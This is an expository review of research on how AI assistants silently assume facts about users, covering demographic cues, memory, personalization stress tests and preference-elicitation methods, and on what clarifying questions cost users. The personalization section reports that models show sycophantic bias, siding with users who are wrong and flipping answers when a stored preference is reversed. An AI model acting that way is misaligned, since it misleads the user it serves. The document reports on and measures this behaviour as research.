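Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how such clues affect recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, then asked five models to recommend five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed every model's recommendations, while hints that the user was white changed none. Those hints may have been too weak, or the models may already recommend the same films to an unknown user as to a white user. In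 that case, a model that uses the typical value makes the same assumption as one that acts on a hint that the user is white.

Telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes made its recommendations more stereotyped. On three of the models, Yan and colleagues also tried removing the part of the activations associated with a hint, which worked at least as well. This method requires access to a model's internals, which ordinary users don't have.

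### TalkTuner, a dashboard for the model's guesses

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TalkTuner, an early system that let users see and correct such guesses. It ran on a Llama 2 model and used probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat showed each estimate with a confidence level. If a user changed an estimate, the system altered the model's activations to match and generated a new answer.

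Users could not have detected some of the differences in the new answers from a single reply. The model's first answer about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, its answer falsely stated that there were no direct flights. A participant who asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got only eight days after he made the same change. Neither reply mentioned the assumption about the user's budget.

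Nineteen people tried the system while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average, although some felt uncomfortable about them, especially when they were wrong. The group was small, highly educated and made up mostly of students and researchers, so other users might find the panel less appealing.

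Later work casts doubt on what the panel displayed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the wording of the conversations alone predicts the same attributes almost as well as the model's activations do. A probe can therefore be accurate because the text contains clues, whether or not the model has combined them into a picture of the user. Garg's result doesn't rule out that the model forms such a picture, and the experiments that altered activations are better evidence that it does, because the answers changed too. But a percentage on a dashboard may reflect how much the user's messages reveal rather than what the model has assumed. A designer who wants to show users an assumption has to check that it affects the advice.

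### Memory of earlier conversations

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all save information about a user and add it to later conversations. This spares people from repeating themselves, but an assistant can also fill a gap with something the user said months ago about another subject.

Users rarely choose what an assistant saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request. About half (52%) contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure or a personal goal. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not save short-lived facts, or sensitive ones such as health information, unless the user asks. Even so, 35% of the participants had health information in their saved memories.

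Dash and colleagues found direct support for 84% of the memories in what the user had said, but even a faithful record can lead to a wrong assumption later. "Has $10,000 of card debt" may be accurate in March and false by September, and nothing prompts the user to correct it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the records of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that memories often turned temporary symptoms into lasting traits. A user who slept badly for a week could keep getting advice meant for someone with insomnia.

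Assistants may also use accurate memories where they are irrelevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with several memory systems and found that adding memory lowered their scores for appropriate personalization by 26% to 61%. The memory systems retrieved personal details even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those details more than twice as much attention (the weight a model places on each part of its input) as the question. Simple systems that looked up old messages lowered scores less than complex ones that built a profile of the user.

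In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a user profile from those of retrieved conversations. Their profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, health and preferences. They tested 13 models for three kinds of error. In irrelevant personalization, a model brings personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. In preference narrowing, it leaves out useful options. In sycophantic bias, it sides with a user who is wrong, or slants an answer toward the user's preferences when it should be neutral.

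The table gives the average scores of the 13 models, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| | No personal information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Most of the harm came from the profile. The first row is the least surprising, since a model can hardly mention personal details it doesn't have. The models also differed widely. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. Users can also easily spot and ignore a needless mention of their job.

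Preference narrowing is more serious, because users can't object when an option they have never heard of is missing. The models left out different useful options depending on attributes such as gender, age and physical health. Sycophancy can be just as hard to notice. When Wang and colleagues reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side, although they had chosen questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user.

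These rates come from a stress test with complete profiles and artificial past conversations. AI models did most of the scoring, though human annotators agreed with them 84% to 90% of the time. Some users may also like a narrower or more sympathetic answer, and the annotators did not always find the changed replies less useful. Still, the results suggest that relying on stored information instead of asking a question carries risks.

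Wang and colleagues also had each model consider, before answering, whether it needed the personal information. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91, but the score for including useful options rose only from 31 to 39. The model had mostly stopped mentioning the profile, but the profile still influenced its recommendations.

### When a silent assumption is harmless

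The average harm from a silent assumption is roughly the share of users it doesn't fit, times how much each of them loses by acting on it, times how likely they are to act before anyone corrects it. For example, if one user in ten has debt at 4% instead of the assumed 20%, and each would lose $200 by acting on the wrong rate, the assumption costs an average of $20 per user. That falls to $5 if three-quarters of the users it doesn't fit notice the mistake in time. An assumption can therefore be harmless if just one of the three factors is close to zero.

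A wrong value matters little when it wastes a few minutes, as a poor film recommendation does. But an assistant may make the same assumption every year, and the losses add up. The $60,000 gap between the simulations with men's and women's messages came mainly from a difference of about three percentage points in the average holding of shares.

Users can easily correct an assumption if the reply reveals it and they can still change course. One man who tried TalkTuner got suggestions for dresses and could see at once what had gone wrong. But a traveler who reads that there are no direct flights to Hawaii has no reason to suspect that the assistant guessed their income. Users may also accept a value simply because the assistant suggested it, so even an assumption that is easy to correct can go uncorrected.

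Differences between users matter only if they change the best option. When a user is choosing between paying off debt and investing, the assistant can assume any interest rate on the debt if every plausible rate is above the return on investing. It is also fairly safe to advise users to build an emergency fund without asking first, because most people need one.

An average can mislead because the three factors are often high for the same people. The gig worker in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles, who has card debt and no savings, is far from the typical user and can't afford to lose even a few hundred dollars. He may also have nobody to check the advice with. An assistant that knows nothing about a user can't tell whether it is talking to someone like him, so when a wrong value would be expensive for a person in his position, it shouldn't silently assume one just because most users would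 be fine.

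## How to choose questions that reveal what a person wants

A user can look up the interest rate on a debt, but not how much risk they are comfortable with. The wording of a question therefore matters more when it asks about preferences than when it asks about facts. Researchers in preference elicitation have studied what form a question should take, which question to ask next, and whether the answers mean what they seem to.

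Suppose someone moving to a new city has to choose between two apartments. On a scale from 0 to 1, apartment A scores 0.9 on commute and 0.3 on space, while apartment B scores 0.4 and 0.7. The missing parameter is w, the weight the person puts on commute, with the remaining 1 − w going to space. A is worth 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) to them, and B is worth 0.4w + 0.7(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 4/9, or about 0.44. This is the threshold value, the value of a parameter at which the best option changes. The person should take A if their w is higher than this and B if it is lower.

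### Four forms of question

| Form | Example | What the answer measures | How hard it is to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | "From 0 to 10, how important is a short commute?" | Strength of preference, on the user's own scale | Easy |
| Pairwise choice | "Would you rather live in A or B?" | Which option the user prefers, but not by how much | Easy unless the options are close |
| Standard gamble | "Would you take B for certain, or a 60% chance of an ideal apartment and a 40% chance of a terrible one?" | Strength of preference, measured by the risk the user would accept | Hard |
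| Critique | "Here is apartment A. What would you change about it?" | Which features bother the user, including ones nobody asked about | Easy once the user can picture the option |

Ratings are easy to give but hard to use, because one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9, and someone who rates both commute and space a 10 hasn't shown which they would sacrifice. A finer scale may not help. In user studies by Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, people who wanted to add detail preferred to express how they felt about an item.

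A pairwise choice makes the person trade commute against space. If they pick A and judge only by those two things, w must be above 4/9, but the choice doesn't show how far above. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, point out that rankings alone can't show how good a second-best option is, so an assistant with only rankings can't tell whether it should keep asking.

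The standard gamble does measure strength of preference. The interviewer changes the percentages until the person has no preference between the certain option and the lottery. If that happens at a 60% chance of the ideal apartment, B has a utility of 0.6, on a scale where the terrible apartment is 0 and the ideal one is 1. The formula for B then gives a w of one third. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the medical version, in which a patient imagines a pill that either cures a condition or causes a painless death. People find such questions difficult, and many answer inconsistently even after training. The result can also depend on the order in which the interviewer tries the percentages. The method also assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory says they should, but they systematically fail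 to do so.

A critique starts from something concrete, so it can reveal a parameter the assistant had never considered, such as a fear of living on the ground floor. But people comment on what they see, so someone shown only apartments without a balcony may never mention that they would like one.

### Adaptive elicitation, step by step

A fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same things. In adaptive elicitation, each answer determines the next question. Chajewska and colleagues' version picks the question with the highest value of information. For the two apartments it works like this:

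1. Start with beliefs about w. Say that, judging by earlier users, w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. A is then better on average, by 0.05, so it is the provisional recommendation. But a person with a w of 0.2 would lose 0.22 by following it, and a person with a w of 0.4 would lose 0.04. Averaged over all four cases, the expected loss is 0.065.
2. Pick the most useful question. "Does the commute matter more to you than space?" separates the two lower weights from the two higher ones and removes the whole loss, so it is worth 0.065. "Does the commute matter at least three times as much?" is worth only 0.03, because a "no" still leaves three weights that call for different apartments. If both buildings have parking, a question about parking is worth nothing.
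3. Update the beliefs. A "no" to the first question leaves weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so the recommendation changes to B.
4. Stop when the expected loss falls below a limit set in advance. Here it has fallen to zero. With a limit of 0.07, the assistant would have recommended A without asking anything.

Chajewska and colleagues applied this method to prenatal testing, which carries a risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often recommended testing to every woman over 35, which assumes without asking how each woman feels about losing a pregnancy and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The researchers took the preferences of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, used four-fifths of the records to form the starting beliefs and the rest to test the method, then rotated the groups.

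Although the decision had 108 possible outcomes, the method needed an average of two to four questions, depending on the mother's age. The resulting advice fell short of each woman's best choice by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst shortfall was 0.28, which is large for a decision like this. With a stricter stopping rule, the method needed six to nine questions on average, and the worst shortfall fell to about 0.09.

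These results are encouraging, but the "answers" came from recorded preferences, so they don't reflect what happens when people get tired, misunderstand a lottery or change their minds. The questions were fairly easy, though an adaptive interview tends to get harder as it goes on. People answer most reliably when a gamble is far from the point where they would be indifferent, and the typical distance from that point fell from 0.41 for the first question to 0.13 by the third.

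Chajewska and colleagues also proved that, for any outcome, the most useful question of this kind asks whether the outcome's utility is above or below a threshold. The assistant usually needs to know only which side of the threshold the user's preference falls on, so measuring it precisely would waste the user's time.

Their method is limited to planning one question ahead. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) instead treats the whole interview as one planning problem. Each question has a penalty, which can reflect how hard it is to answer, and a chance of a wrong "yes" or "no". A computer can do most of the planning beforehand, so the user doesn't have to wait for the next question.

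### Minimax regret, for when there are no odds

Both approaches need starting beliefs, which an assistant may not have. Minimax regret needs only the set of possible values of w. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most an option could fall short of the best choice.

If w could be anything from 0 to 1, apartment A does worst for someone who cares only about space. It gives them 0.3 when B would give them 0.7, a regret of 0.4. B does worst for someone who cares only about the commute, who gets 0.4 instead of 0.9, a regret of 0.5. The rule therefore recommends A.

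Asking whether the commute matters more than space narrows the range of w. If the answer is yes, w is at least 0.5, so A is always better and the largest possible regret from choosing it falls to 0. If the answer is no, w is at most 0.5 and the rule recommends B. B is the wrong choice if w is between 4/9 and 0.5, but the person would lose at most 0.05. Most people would accept that loss rather than answer another question.

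Real decisions have many more parameters. One of Boutilier and colleagues' test problems, renting a car, had about 62 billion possible combinations of features and 435 numbers describing what the customer might want. They compared several ways of choosing the next question. One is to always ask about the number with the widest range of possible values, which cuts that range in half. Its mathematical guarantee is weak here, because halving the upper limit on regret could take 435 questions. Another is to ask only about features of the current recommendation and of the alternative the customer might most regret not getting. This method has no such guarantee but worked much better in simulations.

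Critics usually call minimax regret too cautious because it gives a far-fetched preference as much influence as a common one. If nearly everyone who mentions two toddlers wants more space, an assistant that ignores this discards good evidence. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a few questions usually make the worst-case regret small, and that a good average is little comfort to a person who gets bad advice. They mention procurement clients who wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be missing out on, not a probability.

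Adding a poor option can also change the advice, which is a stranger problem. Suppose we add apartment C, a huge place far out of town that scores 0 on commute and 1 on space. With w unknown, C's largest regret is 0.9, which makes it the riskiest choice. But C raises A's largest regret to 0.7, because a person who cares only about space would now miss out on C by choosing A. B's largest regret stays at 0.5, so the recommendation switches from A to B, and the reason is hard to explain to a user.

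New options can also raise the regret that earlier answers had lowered. After the person has said that the commute does not matter more than space, B's largest regret is only 0.05. When C comes on the market, B's largest regret rises to 0.3, and the rule now favors C. As *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) explains, a low regret for one set of options doesn't mean the system has learned what the person wants, and a guarantee of low regret generally doesn't carry over to a different set. An assistant that keeps finding new apartments may therefore have to keep asking questions.

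Viappiani and Boutilier show that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. If only apartments A and B are available, "Which would you prefer?" settles the choice, while the question about commute and space can still lead the assistant to recommend the one the user likes slightly less. An abstract question is more useful when there are fifty apartments and one answer can rule out half of them.

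### Do people have the preferences these methods look for?

All these methods treat w as a number that the user has and the assistant lacks. Many psychologists doubt that such a number exists before somebody asks for it. In the 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often build a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects which preference they build.

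The best-known evidence comes from gambles. At a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people a safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips. Either bet could also lose chips. People chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe one put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

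People's choices can also conflict with the values they state when no risk is involved. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people took the earlier payment, yet 75% of the time they named a higher cash value for the later one. An assistant giving financial advice would conclude that most of these people are impatient if it asked them to choose, but patient if it asked them to value each payment.

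An even larger gap appeared in a question about two road safety programs. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing number to make the two programs equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by using real money, clearer instructions and larger stakes. They eventually succeeded in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently, but someone choosing a mortgage or a pension gets little practice and often no feedback for decades.

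People's tendency to construct preferences when asked probably interferes with elicitation most when the decision is unfamiliar. Slovic is writing about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A commuter who has spent ten years on crowded trains probably already has a real view about commuting. Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise write in their 2006 book, *The Construction of Preference*, that people must sometimes construct their preferences, using whatever cues are available. Unfortunately, people most want advice about unfamiliar decisions.

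Boutilier and colleagues say that they set aside framing and how people construct preferences, and that their methods never ask a question a user could answer inconsistently. Consistent answers to those questions are therefore no evidence that the user had a settled preference.

An assistant can do better by asking about an important trade-off in two ways, for example with a rating and then a choice between two concrete options. If the answers conflict, it should point out the conflict and help the user think it through instead of averaging the answers. Slovic, quoting earlier work with Gregory and Lichtenstein, compares the person who elicits values to an architect rather than an archaeologist. This comparison implies that the person asking has more responsibility for the answers, because the questions help to form them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic cites, similarly argues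 that doctors cannot simply hand a decision to the patient if explaining the options helps to create the patient's preference.

Assistants also have a practical reason not to save such answers for long. Preferences that shift while people make a decision can shift back within a week, and in one experiment they did so within 15 minutes.

### Risk tolerance is especially hard to measure

Researchers have dozens of ways to measure attitudes to risk, and the results often disagree. In 2017, Andreas Pedroni, Renato Frey and colleagues reported on 1,507 adults who each completed six tasks involving risky choices. The same person could look cautious in one task and bold in another, and even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed between tasks. The researchers called this the risk elicitation puzzle and suggested that people may construct their risk preferences as they respond.

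A companion paper by Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, also from 2017, reports more hopeful results from a comparison of 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and reports of real behavior such as smoking. Questionnaire answers agreed with one another reasonably well, were stable when some participants returned six months later, and were related to what people said they did in real life. They were only weakly related to the choices people made in the tasks. This suggests that a plain question about willingness to take risks may be more useful to an assistant than a cleverly designed gamble.

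Other researchers question whether the disagreement is a puzzle, since people may knowingly take more risk in one task than in another, and such differences aren't mistakes. Some participants may also misunderstand the tasks. Among pension savers, younger people, high earners and white-collar workers gave more stable answers, so a single question may be least reliable for the users whom bad advice would hurt most. Hypothetical stakes are probably not the main cause, since paying people according to their choices usually changes those choices little.

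VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* advises researchers to use a procedure that resembles the decision they are studying, and ideally to use at least two. This is good advice for assistants too. If someone is deciding whether to invest $10,000, the question "If this fell to $7,000 in the first year, would you sell, hold or buy more?" is closer to the real decision than one about lotteries or skydiving. Asking how they reacted to an actual loss would provide a check. If the two answers conflict, the assistant shouldn't base its recommendation on either.

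### Language models as interviewers

Earlier elicitation systems needed a list of features and a formula for combining them, but a language model can ask about anything in ordinary language. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tested it with 388 people.

Each participant spent up to five minutes specifying what they wanted in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In the GATE conditions, GPT-4 interviewed participants by asking yes-or-no questions, asking open-ended questions, or inventing examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and in the article task some labeled existing articles instead. GPT-4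 then predicted each person's answers to new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability it gave to the answer the person chose.

The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three areas, although the moral task had too few participants to rule out chance. People generally found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less mentally demanding than writing a description. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. That could be noise, but one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu. People seem to recognize what they want in a concrete case more easily than they can state it as a rule.

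Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's preferences by comparing the later judgments of interviewed participants with those of participants who had written paragraphs. They found no difference. This is mildly reassuring about language models, but it doesn't answer Slovic, because writing a paragraph also elicits preferences. With 20 to 30 people per condition, the study could also have missed a small shift.

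Much of the later work replaces people with simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to avoid ineffective questions and reports better results than earlier systems, but it used conversations generated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real elicitation could differ. A deeper problem is that a simulated user usually has a written profile, so its preferences exist before the interview starts, and Slovic disputes that this is true of people. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated participants well when the subject was articles or email addresses, but not when it was the ethics of stealing bread.

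Even a simple prompt can reduce the risk of inventing a preference. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a model prompted to ask one question at a time, offer a few levels to choose from, and then write a profile of the user. The prompt also instructs the model to record the evidence for each preference and leave out anything on which the user has no strong view, whereas a system that forces every answer onto a scale from 1 to 5 would record that indifference as a 3.

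In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), US participants read a user's message and compared three replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question to clarify the task or keep the conversation going, and a question meant to explore the topic further. They often preferred the direct answer. They were most open to questions when the message asked for advice, described a dilemma, or concerned creative work or research. Among the exploratory questions, they favored those that invited reflection. But they were judging replies to someone else's message, and people waiting for an answer to their own problem may be less patient.

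People may also answer better if they know what a question is for. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants taught a robot how to carry a coffee mug by answering ten preference questions per task. In some conditions, participants first got an explanation of what the robot's instructions had left unclear, such as how it should behave around a laptop. An assistant helping with the apartments could similarly say, "I can't tell how much you mind commuting, so which of these would you pick?" But mentioning the commute may make it seem more important than it otherwise would.

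No single style of questioning is likely to suit everyone. In the first of two studies for *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), how people responded to questions seemed to depend more on the person than on the task, and participants began to form preferences about how the system should question them. Three of them returned for a three-day trial with at least six sessions each. Afterwards, the researchers showed them a profile of how they seemed to like being asked. Three people are far too few to show which styles work. But if the pattern holds, an assistant also has to find out how each user likes to be questioned, and users may form that preference only after some practice.

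## What questions cost the user

In the debt example, a question cost 50 cents, the value of a minute of the user's time. But questions can also drive people away, annoy them, tire them, or make them reveal things they would rather keep private.

### How researchers measure the burden

Time is the easiest burden to measure. Researchers log how long a task takes or count the turns in a conversation. They can't tell from either number whether the time was well spent, since people also stay longer when a conversation is useful.

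Abandonment is the share of people who leave before they get what they came for. In the experiment behind *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered 11 to 21 questions on average to help a system find a product for them. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Experiments probably understate abandonment, because participants have agreed to take part, while an ordinary user can close the window.

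Between 12% and 17% of the answers in that experiment contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. In the debt example with even odds, asking about the interest rate is worthless if more than 12.5% of answers are wrong, so errors this frequent can cancel the benefit of asking.

Researchers usually measure annoyance by asking people afterwards how satisfied they were. Search engines can also infer it from behavior. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) counted people as dissatisfied if they left a result very quickly or soon retyped a similar search.

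People also rate their own mental effort, often on a seven-point scale. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked separately about the effort of answering an assistant's questions and the mental demand of evaluating its response. Separate ratings are useful because a question that takes effort to answer may leave the user with less to do later.

Loss of privacy is the hardest burden to measure. Researchers can count the words or personal facts that people type, but those counts don't show whether people minded sharing them. Response time doesn't show this either, because a user can give either the interest rate on a car loan or the date of a miscarriage in five seconds.

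### Early evidence from web search

Search engines showed clarifying questions before today's AI assistants existed. For some searches, Microsoft's Bing displayed one above the results, with two to five answers to click. Zamani and colleagues analyzed 74.6 million appearances of these questions. Their main measure was engagement, the rate at which people clicked an answer.

Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" got far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about this?" People who typed a full question were about 64% more likely to click than people who typed other searches, which is encouraging for chat assistants. "What version of Windows are you looking for?" also did well, although Windows 10 got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Most of these people presumably knew their version and hadn't thought to mention it.

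Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the questions than across the search engine as a whole. Zamani and colleagues warn that this comparison is imperfect because Bing asked no question for many searches. People could also choose whether to click, and those who didn't could read the results below the question. Engagement therefore shows which questions people think are worth clicking, but not how they feel about a question that delays the answer.

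Later experiments varied the quality of the questions. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction, while mediocre and poor ones did harm, so asking nothing might be better. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues then tested series of questions with 89 people. For a task about planning a vacation in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what the person would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

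| Questions in the session | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Session time | Relevant results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 2.2 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 56 seconds | 1.6 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 3.0 |

With good questions, people spent about a third longer and found nearly 60% more relevant results. Poor questions added only two seconds but lowered satisfaction, so measuring time alone would have missed the harm. First impressions also seemed to matter, since satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one and 3.33 where it followed another good one.

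Individual ratings varied by about a point, so gaps of this size could be partly due to chance. Middling questions did almost as well as good ones in the second experiment, but not in the first. Both experiments show, however, that a poor question can be worse than none.

### Questions from AI assistants

Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half the participants two questions, each with two options, before answering, and answered the other half immediately. Each person saw three responses of about 200 words, two of which broke one of the scenario's requirements.

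Answering the questions seemed to take little extra effort, which people rated at 2.8 out of 7. They were also more satisfied with the assistant than the other group was (5.3 compared with 4.9). Both groups found the responses about equally demanding to evaluate, but people who answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. Zheng and colleagues left the time spent answering questions out of their analysis, so the total time saved is unclear.

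Some of the saving came from checking less carefully. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were especially likely to miss errors in parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, someone who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan that followed this preference but had the lock arriving a week after the deadline. A question that feels easy can therefore still harm the user if it leads them to trust a response they should have checked. People spending their own money might be more careful than these participants, who had nothing at stake.

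### Google's Wayfinding AI

Two questions test a user's patience only mildly. Google researchers tried longer exchanges with a version of Gemini that they had trained to ask people for relevant details about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies of this "Wayfinding AI", in which 163 people in total asked about their own health concerns.

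In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred to wait for the answer. One participant said it felt "more like the way it would work if you talk to a doctor."

In the main study, 130 US adults used both the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and for at least three minutes each, without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI showed its questions in the main column and its best answer so far in a column beside them. Its first reply included a clarifying question in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini.

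Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its understanding of their goals, and how well it tailored the conversation to their situation. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which assistant they would choose for a future topic. They thought the questions led to a better conversation, but perhaps not enough to make them want to answer more questions next time.

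Conversations with the Wayfinding AI averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69 for ordinary Gemini. The whole increase came from conversations about the cause of a symptom, which averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. On other topics, conversations with the Wayfinding AI were shorter (3.43 turns compared with 4.44), though this difference could be due to chance. An assistant that asks the right question early may save the user several follow-up questions.

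The comparison is limited because the two assistants differed in layout as well as behavior, and because the researchers measured what people thought of the conversations but not whether the health information was right. Participants also had to spend at least three minutes with each assistant, so the study provides little evidence about how many would otherwise have left. As for privacy, 119 people shared their Wayfinding conversations with the researchers and 112 shared their conversations with ordinary Gemini. The questions apparently didn't make people more reluctant to show what they had written, but this is only a rough sign of how they felt about answering.

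The number of questions people will tolerate seems to vary. People answered more than ten when looking for a product, and most of a small group with worrying symptoms accepted four turns of questions before any answer. But in the study of curious questions described earlier, many people judging replies to someone else's message preferred a direct answer. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likable AI models are, uses simulated users with different tastes. Some dislike follow-up questions, some want a best guess followed by exactly one question, and others prefer a numbered list. These users are invented, but giving them all the same limit would be less realistic.

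### The burden of volunteering everything

If an assistant asks nothing, the user has to work out which details matter, provide them, notice when the answer is wrong, and explain how to fix it. Many people don't manage the first two steps. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) found that more than 23% of 600 real requests were severely underspecified.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much work users do to repair answers. People who weren't asked questions first requested changes to 54% of the responses, compared with 40% among people who had answered questions. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. The typical request was 18 words long, and writing it takes more work than choosing between two options twice.

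In medicine, a missing detail can be dangerous, and the user may not know it matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

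When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were worse at naming conditions than people without the models, and no better at choosing what to do.

Better questions could close only part of this gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their score when given the full scenario. Questions could most directly reduce this first drop. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms.

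The second loss, from about 70% to under 35%, was larger and happened because users often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A question that rules out a wrong condition might help here too, but so would a clearer answer.

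All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were acting out a scenario, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. But the participants had the relevant facts on the page and still left some out. When the researchers replaced them with AI-simulated users, the results were better and only weakly predicted how real people did. Tests with simulated users may therefore underestimate how hard it is for people to volunteer the right information.

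Some people would rather answer questions than have an AI system guess. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), people who had said little in a video meeting compared an AI co-host that asked them questions with one that intervened without asking. All but one preferred the co-host that asked, even though they had to answer its questions during a meeting.

### Designs that make questions cheaper

An assistant with several questions can send them in a batch or one at a time. A batch interrupts the user only once. Asking one at a time lets the assistant drop a question that an earlier answer has made pointless.

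Tests of AI agents support asking early. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), two models each attempted 100 software projects. Both did better when they finished asking about the client's requirements before writing any code than when they could keep asking as they worked. One model succeeded on 30 projects only when it asked first, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the numbers were 29 and three. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that learning about the goal of a long task helped only in the first 10% of the work, while details about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. These tests measured the quality of the work but did not measure the patience of the person answering.

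People may say more in a conversation than on a form. In *PreCare* (2025), 12 people used a tool for planning their future medical care, with and without AI assistants that asked them questions. They wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred having the assistants. The extra detail is valuable in a care plan, but users have to type and disclose more to provide it. The two versions differed in more than the pace of the questions, so the result doesn't show that asking questions one at a time is better than asking them all at once.

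Which questions the assistant asks probably matters more than how it groups them. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* gives the example of a user who asks whether their outfit suits an event. An assistant could interrogate them about their height, their pants and their favorite color, or it could ask what they are wearing and what the dress code is.

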